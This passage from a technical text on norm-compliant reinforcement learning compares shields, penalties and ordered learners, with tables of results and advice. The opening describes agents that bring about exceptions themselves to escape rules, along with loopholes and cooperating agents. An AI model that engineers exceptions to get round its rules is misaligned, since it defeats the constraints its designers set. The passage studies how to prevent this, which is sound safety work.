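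Using an exception is often legitimate, because the road may really be blocked or the agent may have had another reason for the act that switched the rule off. Alcaraz therefore counts the agent as responsible if it chose an action that made the exception more likely than some other available action would have. The learner keeps separate Q-values for violations, for exceptions and for acting against a rule that the agent itself switched off, and it applies them in a fixed order before using reward.

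Alcaraz compared three such orders on six small test cases:

| What the agent optimises, in order | Correct behaviour |
|---|---|
| Reward only | 1 of 6 |
| Fewest violations; least use of exceptions it caused; reward | 4 of 6 |
| The same, but before reward it also tries to reach its goals and then to comply even where an exception applies | 5 of 6 |
| As above, but it may use an exception that arose on the way to another legitimate goal | 6 of 6 |

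The cases are tiny and contain no chance events, and the last two methods need the designer to label the agent's goals. None of them covers two agents that switch off each other's rules.

A simpler precaution is for designers of Mealy-machine norms to list every proposition that lifts a ban and check whether the agent can make it true. If it can, the machine's memory can record how the proposition became true. For the tram, the norm could lift the speed limit only if the tram left its last stop on time and then lost time on the way. This closes loopholes one at a time, and only those the designer thinks of.

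### Shield, penalty or both

The case for shields is strongest during training. Suppose a learner gets one chance to break a rule in each of 5,000 episodes and, one time in ten, picks one of its five actions at random. Exploration alone would cause about 100 violations, even if the learner knew the right action from the start. A shield whose model is right would prevent them all. Agents trained with penalties can also break rules after training. The best Pac-Man agents, which learnt from images, still ate about 9 ghosts in 10,000 games. Although that is a good record for a game, the same violation rate would be far too high at a level crossing.

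Penalties also require less from the designer, who must supply a formula for each violation and correct propositions, but no model of what the environment may do. They let the agent weigh conflicting rules against each other, and they lower its value estimates for earlier actions. With γ = 0.9, an unavoidable penalty of 5 points three steps from now makes the present action worth about 3.6 points less, so the agent learns to avoid situations where it would have to break a rule. The trained policy also contains the norm, whereas an agent trained behind a mask may fail when the mask is removed. The agent trained with penalties still needs the automata at run time, because their states are part of what it observes.

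Faulty sensors harm both methods, because a learner may pay a fine for something it did not do.

A designer can combine shielding with penalties. Neufeld and van Berkel's *Normative Narrator* (2026) describes supervisors that mask actions, penalize violations, or do both. With a Mealy-machine norm, the machine determines the set of allowed actions, the automata determine the penalties, and the learner observes the states of both. For a car at a junction, the shield could rule out collisions, while penalties could discourage stopping in the middle and, if the car has stopped there, staying once the way is clear.

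The shield has to take precedence over the penalties. If avoiding a collision requires the car to stop in the middle of the junction, it stops and receives the penalty. The penalty cannot push the car into a crash, because the shield blocks the actions that would cause one, but the car can learn from it to approach the junction more carefully. The restrictions and penalties are fixed functions of the product state, so with a single learner the convergence argument for shields still applies.

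| Kind of rule | Suitable method | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Must never fail, and a reliable model shows that the agent can always obey | shield | errors in the model or sensors |
| Has exceptions known in advance | shield, with ban and exceptions in one machine | exceptions that the agent can bring about itself |
| Applies only after a violation | separate penalties for the original rule and the follow-up duty | violations during training |
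| Conflicts with another rule, with a clear order of priority and a small environment | ordered bolts | time and memory needed to compute the penalties |
| Conflicts with another rule in a large environment, or where some risk is unavoidable | penalties found by sampling | cost of training many agents; late fines |
| Arrives after the agent has finished training | supervisor, or emergency planning if a model exists | a policy that gets stuck because it never learnt the rule |
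| Has exceptions that the agent can cause | memory of the cause, or a learner that counts self-made exceptions | loopholes nobody thought of; agents that cooperate |
| No model, but violations do no harm in a simulator | penalties in the simulator | rare violations after deployment |
| Part of a mixed set, some of which must never fail | shield for those rules, penalties for the rest | fines that the shield makes unavoidable |
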